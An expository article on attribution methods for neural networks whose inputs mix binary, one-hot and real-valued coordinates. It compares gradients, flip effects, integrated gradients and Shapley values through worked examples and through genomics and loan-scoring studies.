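# Attribution methods for neural networks with mixed binary and real-valued inputs

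## Mixed inputs and the methods that score them

An attribution method scores how much each input of a neural network contributed to one of the network's outputs. For a network that turns an X-ray into the probability of a disease, the scores form a map with one number per pixel, and a doctor can check which parts of the image raised the probability. Developers use the same kind of map to find faults in a model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines the network as a function of $n$ real numbers and an attribution as a list of $n$ scores, one for each number, relative to a second input used for comparison.

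Much of the early work on attribution dealt with images. A pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount, so it makes sense to use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each pixel's brightness. Many networks also take binary inputs, which cannot change by a tiny amount because they can only be 0 or 1. A mixed input is a vector that combines binary and real-valued inputs.

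Mixed inputs occur in many fields. The chess program AlphaZero takes a stack of 8 × 8 grids, most of them binary (for example, whether a pawn stands on each square) and two holding scaled-down move counters (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021). *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) introduces attribution with the example of loan decisions. A typical loan form has yes/no fields, such as whether the applicant owns a home or has defaulted before, alongside amounts such as income and the sum requested. In medicine, Dolci, Cruciani and colleagues classify patients using 565 genetic variants, each coded 0, 1 or 2, together with a brain scan and 1,378 measures of how activity in different brain networks correlates (*An interpretable generative multimodal neuroimaging-genomics framework for decoding Alzheimer’s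 disease*, 2025).

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, write the simplest mixed input space as $\{0,1\}^m \times \mathbb{R}^{n-m}$, with $m$ binary coordinates followed by $n-m$ real ones. Real data sets usually don't fit this form exactly.

### Kinds of coordinate

A binary coordinate takes one of two values, usually 0 or 1, but other pairs occur. In the particle-collision data that Hama and colleagues analyse, a particle's charge is −1 or +1.

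A category with more than two options needs more than one coordinate. It is usually encoded as a one-hot group, which has one binary coordinate per option and sets exactly one of them to 1. An employment field with the options employed, self-employed, retired and unemployed becomes four coordinates, and a retired applicant has (0, 0, 1, 0). DNA is encoded the same way, with four coordinates at each position for the four possible nucleotides. The network in *An interpretable bimodal neural network characterizes the sequence and preexisting chromatin predictors* takes each sequence of 500 positions as a 4 × 500 one-hot matrix.

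Ordinal coordinates take a few values that have an order. For example, each genetic variant above is coded as the number of a person's two copies of a stretch of DNA that carry the mutation. One copy lies between none and two, whereas employment categories such as "self-employed" have no such order, but nobody can carry one and a half copies. Real-valued coordinates can take any value in a range.

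Whether an input is treated as discrete or continuous is partly the model builder's choice. In a data set of house prices in Bangalore, Hama and colleagues treat the number of bedrooms as continuous, though it is a whole number. The models banks use to make forecasts for stress tests and loan-loss accounting often sort balances and other continuous loan attributes into discrete buckets, according to *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026).

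### Valid inputs and observed support

A valid input is one that the encoding can produce. Every binary coordinate is 0 or 1 (or whichever two values the coding uses), and every one-hot group contains a single 1. For example, there are $2^{2000}$ ways to fill a 4 × 500 matrix with zeros and ones, but only $4^{500} = 2^{1000}$ of them encode a DNA sequence.

The observed support is the set of combinations that occur in the data, and it is usually much smaller still. The Bangalore model has 36 binary inputs, which allow about 69 billion combinations, but the data set has 1,591 complete records, so at most 1,591 combinations have an observed price.

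An input can be odd because it is invalid or because it is unlike the data the network was trained on. An averaged particle with a charge near zero is invalid, since no particle in the data could have that charge (Hama and colleagues call such points "unphysical"). A DNA position that is one quarter of each nucleotide is also invalid. A loan form from a 19-year-old who ticked "retired" is valid, but the network may never have been trained on anything like it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a minimal example of the second kind. If two binary features always have the same value in the data, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are outside the support even though each coordinate looks normal on its own.

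The network still computes an output when a binary input is set to a fraction. A chess network, for example, will evaluate a board with 0.37 of a pawn on e4. But training compares outputs with targets only at inputs from the data, all of which are valid. The network's outputs between valid inputs are a by-product of the weights that training happened to reach.

### Baseline and completeness

Many attribution methods measure contributions by comparing the actual input $x$ with a reference input $x'$, called the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues justify this by the way people assign blame. When people call something a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents that absence. For images, they use a black image as the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices: the zero vector, the mean of the data, and an example from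 the training set.

Of these choices, an example from the training set is always a valid input. A mean usually is not, because the mean of a yes/no field is the fraction of people who answered yes. Whether zero is valid depends on the coding. It means "no" in a 0/1 field but has no meaning for a charge of −1 or +1, and a one-hot group of all zeros describes an applicant with no employment status.

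A method has the property of completeness if its scores add up to the whole difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Here $a_i$ is the score of input $i$ and $f$ is the network. This property is also called efficiency, local accuracy or summation to delta. It puts the scores in the units of the output, which is useful when the scores should read as parts of a quantity such as an insurance premium. It does not determine how to divide the difference among the inputs, so many lists of scores satisfy it.

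### Five basic scores

*Gradient saliency* is the partial derivative of the output with respect to an input, at the input in question:

$$\mathrm{Sal}_i(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

The gradient with respect to coordinate $i$ is the slope of the output in the direction of that coordinate. It needs no baseline, and one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all coordinates. The sign of the slope separates evidence for an output from evidence against it. The original saliency maps for images used the absolute value, which hides this difference, as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

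*Gradient times input* multiplies the slope by the value of the coordinate:

$$\mathrm{GI}_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, derive gradient × input from a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the network as linear with the slopes it has at $x$. Extending this approximation to the zero vector gives $f(0) \approx f(x) - \sum_i x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$, so the products add up approximately to $f(x) - f(0)$. The method therefore has an implicit baseline of zero. The accuracy of the approximation depends on how much the network curves between $x$ and zero.

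The *flip effect* applies to a binary input. It is the change in the output when that input is switched and all the others stay as they are:

$$\mathrm{Flip}_i(x) = f(x_{[i=1]}) - f(x_{[i=0]})$$

The notation $x_{[i=1]}$ means the vector $x$ with its $i$-th coordinate set to 1. With this sign convention, the flip effect is positive when a "yes" raises the output, whatever the applicant answered. A real-valued input has no opposite value to flip to, but one can replace its value with the baseline value and compute the change in output, $f(x) - f(x_{[i=x'_i]})$. With a baseline of zero, this is the method Ancona and colleagues call Occlusion-1. Switching a single coordinate in a one-hot group makes the input invalid by leaving the group with two ones or none, so a valid change must move the 1 from one option to another.

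*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance that the coordinate travels:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

The line starts at the baseline when $\alpha = 0$ and reaches the input when $\alpha = 1$. In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points, typically 20 to 300, approximates the integral. Completeness follows from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ grows, the output changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 shows that the total change $f(x) - f(x')$ equals the sum of the scores. The argument requires the network to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which holds for the usual building blocks.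 The method is also used on data other than images. For example, *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* applies it to genetic variants.

The *Shapley value* comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. To apply it to a network, one starts at the baseline and changes the coordinates to their actual values one at a time, in some order, noting how much the output changes at each step. The Shapley value of an input is the average of its step over all possible orders. Written as a sum over sets of features,

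$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs and $v(S)$ is the output when the inputs in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Completeness is easy to see here, since in any one order the steps lead from $f(x')$ to $f(x)$ and must add up to the difference. The price is computation, as there are $2^n$ sets to evaluate. This version with a single baseline is the one that Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley. Others fill in the missing features from the distribution of the data, and the scores can then come out very differently.

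Sarpong and Commey's running example, the product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), shows how attributions can depend on the baseline and fail completeness. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give (1/2, 1/2), which sums to 1, as completeness requires. With the baseline (1, 0), they both give (0, 1), because only the second input differs from its baseline value. Both answers are valid because they compare the same prediction with different baselines. The flip effects at (1, 1) are (1, 1), because switching off either input takes the output from 1 to 0. They sum to 2, twice the difference in output between (1, 1) and (0, 0), so flip effects do not satisfy completeness in general.

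### The five scores on a linear model

Consider a model with one binary input $b$ and one real input $r$:

$$f(b, r) = 2b + 3r$$

The output is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 3.5 at the input $b = 1$, $r = 0.5$.

| Score | For $b$ | For $r$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Flip effect (for $r$, replacement by 0) | 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 | 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 | 3.5 |
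| Integrated gradients | (1 − 0) × 2 = 2 | (0.5 − 0) × 3 = 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Shapley value | average of 2 and 2 = 2 | average of 1.5 and 1.5 = 1.5 | 3.5 |

Gradient saliency returns the coefficients, (2, 3). Every other method returns coefficient times value, (2, 1.5). People who work with linear models have long looked at both. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) presents the gradient of a deep network as the natural analogue of a linear model's coefficients. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, begins with coefficient times value, treating categorical features as zeros and ones, and notes that these products sum to the prediction minus the intercept.

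The methods agree because the model is linear. The slope $w_i$ of an input is then the same everywhere, so averaging it along a line changes nothing, and it doesn't matter which other inputs have already changed. Any method that compares the input with the baseline must therefore give $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. Ancona and colleagues prove a stronger statement about a group of methods that includes gradient times input, integrated gradients and Occlusion-1. With these methods, the scores in every subset of inputs add up to the change in output from removing that subset only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task at hand, because one number per input can't record how inputs act together. When the model does behave linearly, the methods all give the same scores.

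All five methods, including the gradient, give $b$ a score of 2, because $b$ changes by exactly 1 and the effect of that change therefore equals the slope. If the same yes/no field were coded as −1 and +1, with the model adjusted to keep every prediction the same, the gradient would fall to 1 while the flip effect would still be 2. If the applicant had answered "no" instead, so that $b = 0$ in the original coding, the flip effect would also still be 2, but integrated gradients, the Shapley value and gradient times input would all give $b$ a score of 0, because $b$ would already be at its baseline value. Apart from such cases, the choice among the baseline methods makes no difference with a fixed 0/1 coding and a linear model. Showing how they differ requires a nonlinear model.

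### The gated example

A very small one is enough:

$$F(b, r) = \mathrm{ReLU}(r + Mb - M)$$

Here $b$ is 0 or 1, $r$ lies between 0 and 1, and $M$ is a fixed number of at least 1. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network is a single ReLU with weight 1 on $r$, weight $M$ on $b$ and a constant term of $-M$.

When $b = 1$, the terms $Mb$ and $-M$ cancel, and the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(r) = r$. When $b = 0$, the argument is $r - M$, which is never positive because $r$ is at most 1 and $M$ is at least 1, so the output is 0. The binary input works as a gate that lets $r$ through or blocks it. On a loan form, $b$ might record whether the bank has verified the applicant's income, and $r$ might be that income scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so that unverified income doesn't affect the output.

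A network could plausibly contain gates of this sort. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests attribution methods on small hand-built networks, and two of its designs are similar to the gated example. In one, a categorical feature cancels the effect of a continuous one, as when a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature reading uninformative. In the other, a binary feature selects which of two weights a continuous feature receives. The paper's example is a credit score in which the importance of salary depends on whether the client is "old" or "young". The gated example is the special case of this second design in which the two weights are 0 and 1.

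Neither result depends on $M$. For every $M$ of at least 1, the network computes $r$ when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed, so $F(b, r) = br$ on valid inputs. Networks with $M = 1$ and $M = 1000$ therefore cannot be distinguished by any data set of valid inputs, however large, and training that minimises only the error on such data does not favour one of these values over the other.

The networks differ when $b$ is between 0 and 1, but the form doesn't allow those values. For example, at $b = 0.9$ and $r = 0.5$, the output is 0.4 for $M = 1$, 0.3 for $M = 2$, and 0 for $M = 10$.

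Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give identical scores to any two functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks whose outputs agree for all inputs. They call this condition implementation invariance. Whether it applies to the gated example depends on what "all inputs" means. If it means all vectors of real numbers, the networks with $M = 1$ and $M = 1000$ compute different functions, and their scores may differ. If it means all valid inputs, they compute the same function, and their scores should match. The two readings are nearly equivalent for images but not for mixed inputs.

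### What an attribution might be asked to tell

The five scores measure different things, and the difference shows even in a linear model. Ancona and colleagues imagine a model of an investor's capital in ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with \$100,000 in the first investment and \$1,000 in the second. The two investments rank in opposite orders depending on the question, and both rankings are correct. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the slopes, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second. An investor asking where the final \$115,000 came from should compare the products of slope and amount, \$105,000 and \$10,000, which put the first investment well ahead.

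Gradient saliency measures local sensitivity, or how the output responds to a very small change in an input, such as one more dollar of income. This is an ordinary question for an income or a move counter, but for a yes/no field it concerns how the network responds to a value slightly below 1 or slightly above 0.

Someone who has been refused a loan may have a more practical concern, namely whether the decision would have been different with one box ticked the other way. That is the effect of a switch, and for a single binary field the flip effect is the answer by definition. It compares two complete inputs, both of them valid if the field is free to vary on its own, though the second may lie outside the observed support. (It is a fact about the model in any case. Whether the applicant would actually have repaid is a causal question about the world, and an attribution does not settle it.)

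Determining where the capital came from means dividing a difference in output among the inputs. This requires a baseline and a rule for dividing joint effects, which are changes the inputs produce only in combination. The investment model has no joint effects, but in the gated example the entire difference is a joint effect. Going from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 0.5) raises the output from 0 to 0.5, but only opening the gate or only raising $r$ to 0.5 leaves the output at 0. The values of $F$ at these four valid points do not by themselves determine how much of the 0.5 to credit to $b$ and how much to $r$.

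## What a gradient means at a binary input

Two networks can give the same output for every valid input and still have different gradients for a binary input. The argument has three premises:

1. The data constrain the network's values only at the inputs they contain.
2. In the data, every binary coordinate is exactly 0 or 1. If all inputs are binary, the data lie on the corners of a cube.
3. The gradient for a binary input depends on outputs between the corners. At $b = 1$ it is the limit of $\frac{f(1) - f(1-h)}{h}$ as $h$ shrinks to 0, and no valid input has $b = 1 - h$.

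The data therefore do not determine the gradient for a binary input. Continuity requires the output to approach $f(1)$ as $b$ approaches 1, but the output can do so at any rate, and the gradient is that rate.

Adding the term $c\,b(1-b)$ to the output of any network $f$ with a binary input $b$ changes nothing at $b = 0$ or $b = 1$, because the term is 0 at both. But it changes the gradient with respect to $b$ by $c$ at $b = 0$ and by $-c$ at $b = 1$. Since $c$ can be any number, the gradient at either point can take any value without changing the output at $b = 0$ or $b = 1$.

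*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves a more general result for data that lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space. For any classifier with bounded slopes, there is another that gives the same outputs everywhere on the surface but whose slopes perpendicular to the surface can be chosen freely. A real-valued input can add a dimension to the surface, but a binary input can't, because its two values are isolated points. The slope for a binary input can therefore always be chosen freely.

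"Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent" gives the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (coded −1 or +1) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient equals these weights, so it reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. This term is 0 for every applicant, so no decision changes, but the gradient becomes 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for taxes, which makes gender look negligible.

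Because gender takes only two values, the bank could even make the slope for gender exactly 0 for every applicant without changing any decision. It would add $0.45(g - g^3)$ to the score, where $g$ is gender, coded as −1 or +1. The added term is 0 at both values, so every applicant's score stays the same.

Anders and colleagues propose fixing this by keeping only the part of the gradient that runs along the surface of the data. This works for income and taxes, which move together. For a binary input $b$, it would reduce the score to zero, because no direction along the surface changes $b$.

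### Gradients of the gated example

In the gated example, $F(b, r) = \mathrm{ReLU}(r + Mb - M)$, no one has to tamper with the network to get an arbitrary gradient. At an input $(1, r)$ with $r$ above 0, the ReLU is active, so the gradient is $M$ for $b$ and 1 for $r$. At an input $(0, r)$ with $r$ below $M$, the ReLU is inactive and both gradients are 0. The flip effect of $b$ is $r$ in both cases. With $r = 0.5$:

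| $M$ | Gradient for $b$ at (1, 0.5) | Gradient for $b$ at (0, 0.5) | Flip effect of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1000 | 1000 | 0 | 0.5 |

The numbers differ because the output rises unevenly between the corners. As $b$ goes from 0 to 1, the output stays at 0 until $b$ reaches $1 - r/M$, then climbs with slope $M$ over the remaining distance $r/M$, rising by $r$ in total. The gradient is therefore 0 at $b = 0$ and $M$ at $b = 1$.

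On the loan form, where $b$ records whether the bank has verified an applicant's income, the gradient for $b$ is $M$ for every verified applicant with an income above 0. It is the same for incomes of 0.01 and 1, although verification affects the output a hundred times more for an income of 1. For an unverified applicant, the gradients for $b$ and income are both 0, although verifying an income of 0.5 would raise the output by 0.5.

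The gradient for $r$ does not have this problem because incomes vary in the data, so the valid outputs show a slope of 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed. In a gradient map for a mixed input, therefore, only the scores of the real-valued inputs reflect slopes that the data could have determined.

### What else constrains the slope

A training run produces one set of weights, which determines the gradient at each input. Those weights depend on the data, the architecture, the random initial weights and any penalty on large weights. The last three all shape how the network behaves between the two values of a binary input, and in principle they could make the gradient sensible.

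In a linear model with 0/1 inputs, the gradient always equals the flip effect. Adding a single ReLU can make them differ, as the gated example shows.

The initial weights can determine the value of $M$. Suppose plain gradient descent trains the gated network, and the closed gate outputs 0 throughout training. Then only examples with $b = 1$ change the weights. These examples always change the weight on $b$ and the constant term by the same amount, so the difference between the two stays fixed. At a perfect fit, the weight on $b$ is $M$ and the constant term is $-M$, so $M$ is half the initial difference. The random initialization therefore determines the gradient for $b$.

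A penalty on large weights removes this arbitrariness. If incomes in the data go up to 1, a weak penalty pushes $M$ down towards 1, the smallest value that still fits. The gradient for $b$ is then about 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed. Neither value equals the flip effect unless $r$ is 1 or 0.

In *Representable but Unlearned*, Khodagholi and Yousefi (2026) tested how much freedom trained networks have in practice, using graph neural networks that predict how strongly chemically modified RNA molecules silence a gene. Four types of connection between parts of a molecule occur in no training example, so 8,192 of the weights in one version of the network cannot affect any training prediction. Shifting those weights by a quarter of their typical size left all 2,518 training predictions identical to the last bit. Predictions for other molecules changed by up to 0.0033, and input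 gradients by up to 0.0059. These changes are small, but the network's predictions for those molecules also vary little, with a standard deviation of about 0.007.

Khodagholi and Yousefi also warn against over-interpreting changes in weights. AdamW, a common training algorithm, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including weights that no example uses. A weight can therefore change a lot even if the labels had no effect on it.

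### Training between the corners

The training data could also include inputs between the corners. In *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) point out that biologists often represent a DNA position by the frequencies of the four nucleotides, which are fractions that sum to 1. Most networks train on exact sequences, however, so someone would have to construct the intermediate examples. Majdandzic and colleagues name several techniques for doing so, including mixup and randomised smoothing, as remedies that researchers have yet to explore for this problem.

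Mixup creates a new example by averaging two inputs, and their targets, with the same weights. If a network's only input is binary, training on these examples makes its output follow the straight line from $f(0)$ to $f(1)$, so the gradient equals the flip effect.

With mixed inputs the result is different, because mixup also averages the real-valued coordinates. Suppose that in the gated example $r$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, whether the gate is open or closed. Mixing an open-gate example $(1, r_1)$, with weight $1 - h$, and a closed-gate example $(0, r_0)$, with weight $h$, produces an input with $b = 1 - h$ and real coordinate $s = (1-h)r_1 + h r_0$. Its target is $(1-h)r_1$, which equals $s - h r_0$. For small $h$, the average of $r_0$ over such examples is close to 0.5, so the network that fits them best has a slope of 0.5 in $b$ at $(1, s)$, whatever the value of $s$. For every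 verified applicant, the slope would therefore match the average flip effect in the data instead of the applicant's own.

Mixing only pairs of inputs that differ just in $b$ would give the right slope, $r$. Such pairs are rare in real data, so the output for the second input would usually have to come from the network itself.

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input and leaves the target unchanged. If the noise is small compared with the distance from 0 to 1, the network learns to give the same output at $b = 0.95$ as at $b = 1$. This pushes the gradient for $b$ towards 0, however large the flip effect is. Each technique makes the gradient more definite, but the gradient's value then depends on which training points someone chose to add between the corners.

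### Estimating a flip from a gradient

The gradient can still be a good estimate of the flip effect if the network is nearly linear between the two corners. For a smooth network, Taylor's theorem gives

$$f(1) - f(0) = f'(1) - \tfrac{1}{2} f''(\xi)$$

where the derivatives are with respect to $b$ and $\xi$ lies somewhere between 0 and 1. The error is half the curvature at that point. A ReLU network consists of straight pieces, so the estimate is exact if no unit switches on or off along the way. In the gated example the only unit does switch, and the gradient at $b = 1$ overshoots the flip effect by $M - r$.

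Flipping one binary input is less likely to switch a hidden unit on or off when the unit sums many inputs. *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient* (Hechtlinger, 2016) describes such a case, in which a network with two hidden layers classified film reviews as positive or negative. Each binary input recorded whether a particular word occurred in the review. Hechtlinger averaged the gradient for each word over 25,000 test reviews. "Excellent" had the highest average, 0.096, and "worst" the lowest, −0.160. A linear rule that used these averages as weights agreed with the network on 99.6% of the reviews.

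Hechtlinger acknowledges that the derivative treats each binary input as if it could take values slightly different from 0 and 1. This did little harm in this network because the network had learned something close to a linear rule. But the agreement concerns only the final classification, and averaging over thousands of reviews can cancel errors that matter in a single review.

Genomics provides a more direct test, because researchers there often compute the exact flips too. In silico mutagenesis replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with each of the other three, one at a time, and records the change in the network's output. A sequence of $L$ letters needs $3L$ extra evaluations. In a one-hot group, a replacement moves the old letter's coordinate from 1 to 0 and the new letter's from 0 to 1, so the first-order estimate of its effect is

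$$\text{gradient for the new letter} - \text{gradient for the old letter}$$

*Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments* (Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi, 2024) compares this estimate with exact mutagenesis. The paper's network takes 251 letters of DNA and predicts how accessible that stretch is in 81 types of mouse immune cell. On 9,158 test sequences, the correlation between estimated and exact effects averaged 0.7 and was at least 0.6 in 87% of the comparisons.

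A correlation of 0.7 means that a straight-line fit to the estimates accounts for about half of the variance in the exact effects. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all exactly ten times too large would still have a correlation of 1. Sasse and colleagues note in the method's favour that exact mutagenesis results from two separately trained copies of the network have an average correlation of only 0.58. This is a reason not to trust fine details of either kind of map as biology, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate for the network being explained.

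The quality of the estimate varied with how the network was built and trained. It fell to 0.61 when the network used ReLUs throughout, with no loss of predictive accuracy. Training with AdamW raised it to 0.82 but made the predictions worse. During one training run it peaked at 0.85 after seven passes through the data and had dropped to 0.71 by the eleventh, when the network predicted the test data best. Sasse and colleagues suggest that the network learns linear relationships first and interactions between letters later, and that a gradient captures only the linear relationships well.

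Valencia and Hendrix (2023), in *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, found a similar pattern in two networks that distinguish RNA that codes for proteins from RNA that does not. The better network had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.961, against 0.911 for the other. They tried several gradient-based estimates of mutation effects on both networks, and the best estimate for the better network agreed with exact mutagenesis much less closely than the worst estimate for the weaker one. Averaging over many RNA molecules improved the agreement considerably. In the better network, the best estimate of the average effect of mutations along the length of a molecule had a correlation with the exact average of 0.83 for coding RNA and 0.97 for non-coding RNA.

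Both studies suggest that gradients predict the effects of flips less accurately in networks that have learned more interactions, which are often the networks that most need explaining. Gradients are still useful because they are fast. For ten sequences of 20,000 letters, Sasse and colleagues needed 6,127 seconds for exact mutagenesis and 0.75 seconds for the gradient estimate. The time saved is trivial with fewer inputs. A form with 36 yes/no fields needs only 37 evaluations to get the exact effect of every flip. Even for long DNA sequences, researchers interested in particular mutations compute their effects exactly. The 2026 paper *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data* does this for each genetic variant in its data set, subtracting the predicted gene activity for the reference sequence from the prediction for the altered one.

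### One-hot groups and the mean correction

One-hot groups add another kind of arbitrariness, which is present even in a linear model. The coordinates of a group always sum to 1, so adding a constant $c$ to every weight in the group adds exactly $c$ to the output. Subtracting $c$ from the constant term cancels this:

$$\sum_k (w_k + c)\,x_k + (w_0 - c) = \sum_k w_k x_k + w_0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \sum_k x_k = 1$$

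Here $w_k$ is the weight on option $k$ and $w_0$ is the constant term. Take the employment field from the loan form, with some made-up weights and $c = 10$:

| | Employed | Self-employed | Retired | Unemployed | Constant term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 1 |
| Shifted weights | 10.5 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 9.6 | −9 |
| Either set, minus its mean | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | |

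Both models output 1.1 for a retired applicant, but the gradient for "retired" is 0.1 in one and 10.1 in the other, and the gradient for "unemployed" changes sign. In a neural network, the same shift can happen separately in each first-layer unit. It moves the gradients of all options in the group by the same amount and leaves the output for every valid input unchanged.

In *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call such shifts gauge freedoms, a term from physics, and describe the conventions biologists use to remove them. One convention makes the weights at each position sum to zero. Another sets the weight of a chosen reference letter to zero, so each other weight is the effect of mutating from the reference to that letter. Both conventions give the same differences between the weights at a position. A squared penalty on the weights also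 selects one convention, but it also changes the predictions, which switching conventions does not.

Majdandzic and colleagues apply the zero-sum convention to gradients. For DNA, the four coordinates at a position satisfy $x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T = 1$, which defines a flat three-dimensional region in four-dimensional space. The part of this region with no negative coordinates is a simplex, and its corners are the four letters. The direction perpendicular to it is

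$$n = \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1, 1, 1)$$

To remove the part of the gradient $G$ that points off the simplex, one subtracts its projection on $n$:

$$G - (G \cdot n)\,n = G - \mu\,(1,1,1,1), \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{4}(G_A + G_C + G_G + G_T)$$

The correction therefore subtracts the group's mean gradient from each member's gradient. It takes one line of code, and the last row of the employment table shows that it makes the two models agree.

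To test the correction, Majdandzic and colleagues used an existing data set of 20,000 artificial DNA sequences, each 200 letters long. The sequences contain motifs, which are short patterns that real proteins recognise, in known places, so it is clear which positions ought to matter. Positive sequences contained three to five motifs from a small core set, and negative sequences contained motifs from a set of 100 background motifs. They trained four convolutional networks to tell the two classes apart, each from 50 random initialisations, and compared the attribution maps with the known motifs before and after the correction. The corrected maps matched the motifs better on all three similarity measures, both for gradient saliency and for three methods that average gradients.

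They also measured the angle between the gradient and the simplex. At 45°, the part that the correction removes accounts for half of the gradient's squared length. The table compares the shares of positions with large angles with the shares calculated from geometry for gradients that point in uniformly random directions in four dimensions.

| Angle to the simplex | Share of positions, Majdandzic and colleagues | Share for random directions |
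|---|---|---|
| Above 30° | about 20–40% | 39% |
| Above 45° | about 10–20% | 18% |
| Above 60° | about 5–15% | 6% |

At the upper end of the ranges, the gradients are no better aligned with the simplex than random directions are. Majdandzic and colleagues' description of the learned functions as largely aligned with the simplex therefore seems generous. However, many of the large angles occur at positions where the gradient is small, so they often have little visible effect on the map. The networks the group trained on real data had similar angles.

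Larger random initial weights led to larger off-simplex gradients, probably for much the same reason as with $M$ in the gated example. Adding the same number to every weight in a group and subtracting it from the constant term changes no output, so plain gradient descent never moves the weights in that direction, and their initial component along it remains. This holds only roughly for the networks in the experiment, which used a different training algorithm and a weak penalty on large weights. Majdandzic and colleagues found that the correction can also serve as a penalty during training, to keep the network's gradients close to the simplex.

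Sasse and colleagues derive the same formula from mutagenesis. The corrected score of the letter that is present estimates, to first order, how far the output lies above its average over all four possible letters. The score can therefore be interpreted in terms of valid inputs, but it has the errors of any first-order estimate.

Those errors can be as large as before. Suppose the gate in the gated example has two coordinates, "open" and "closed", and the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(r - M x_{\text{closed}})$. The valid outputs are again $r$ and 0. When the gate is open and $r$ is above 0, the gradients are 0 for "open" and $-M$ for "closed", and the correction changes them to $M/2$ and $-M/2$. The estimated effect of closing the gate is still $-M$, while the true effect is $-r$. The data do not determine slopes inside the simplex either, because exact sequences occupy only its corners,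 although Majdandzic and colleagues regard the part of the gradient within the simplex as supported by the data.

### A position that never varies

Khodagholi and Yousefi give a counterexample that does not depend on curvature. Suppose that every RNA sequence in the data has the letter G at some position, and consider the function

$$f(x) = \theta\, x_A$$

where $x_A$ is 1 if the letter at that position is A, and $\theta$ is any number. The function is 0 for every sequence in the data. Its gradient at that position is $(\theta, 0, 0, 0)$ for A, C, G and U, and subtracting the mean gives

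$$\theta\left(\tfrac{3}{4}, -\tfrac{1}{4}, -\tfrac{1}{4}, -\tfrac{1}{4}\right)$$

The correction removes only the direction that leaves the simplex. If a position has the same letter throughout the data, the data also do not constrain the gradient in the three directions within the simplex, so the corrected gradient can still be any size.

Real data sets contain such positions. Khodagholi and Yousefi examined 30,483 RNA sequences of nine letters from a splicing experiment. The fourth letter is always G and the fifth is always C or U, so five combinations of letter and position never occur. In a network whose first layer has $h$ units, each connected to every input, this leaves $5h$ weights that no example uses. They did not measure how much these weights distort the attributions of a trained network, so this case does not show how serious the problem usually is.

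Exact mutagenesis would not solve this problem. The function is linear, so replacing G with A changes the output by exactly $\theta$, as the gradient predicts. This flip effect correctly describes the network, but $\theta$ may be just an initial weight that training never changed. The same can happen when someone flips only one of two yes/no fields that always have the same answer in the data.

### Faithful to the network or supported by the data

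Khodagholi and Yousefi separate three claims that people often run together. The first is that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes the network. The second is that training supports a dependence, meaning that the training computation constrains it. The third is that a prediction agrees with an effect measured in an experiment. A faithful gradient establishes only the first claim, and good overall accuracy is not enough to establish any of them.

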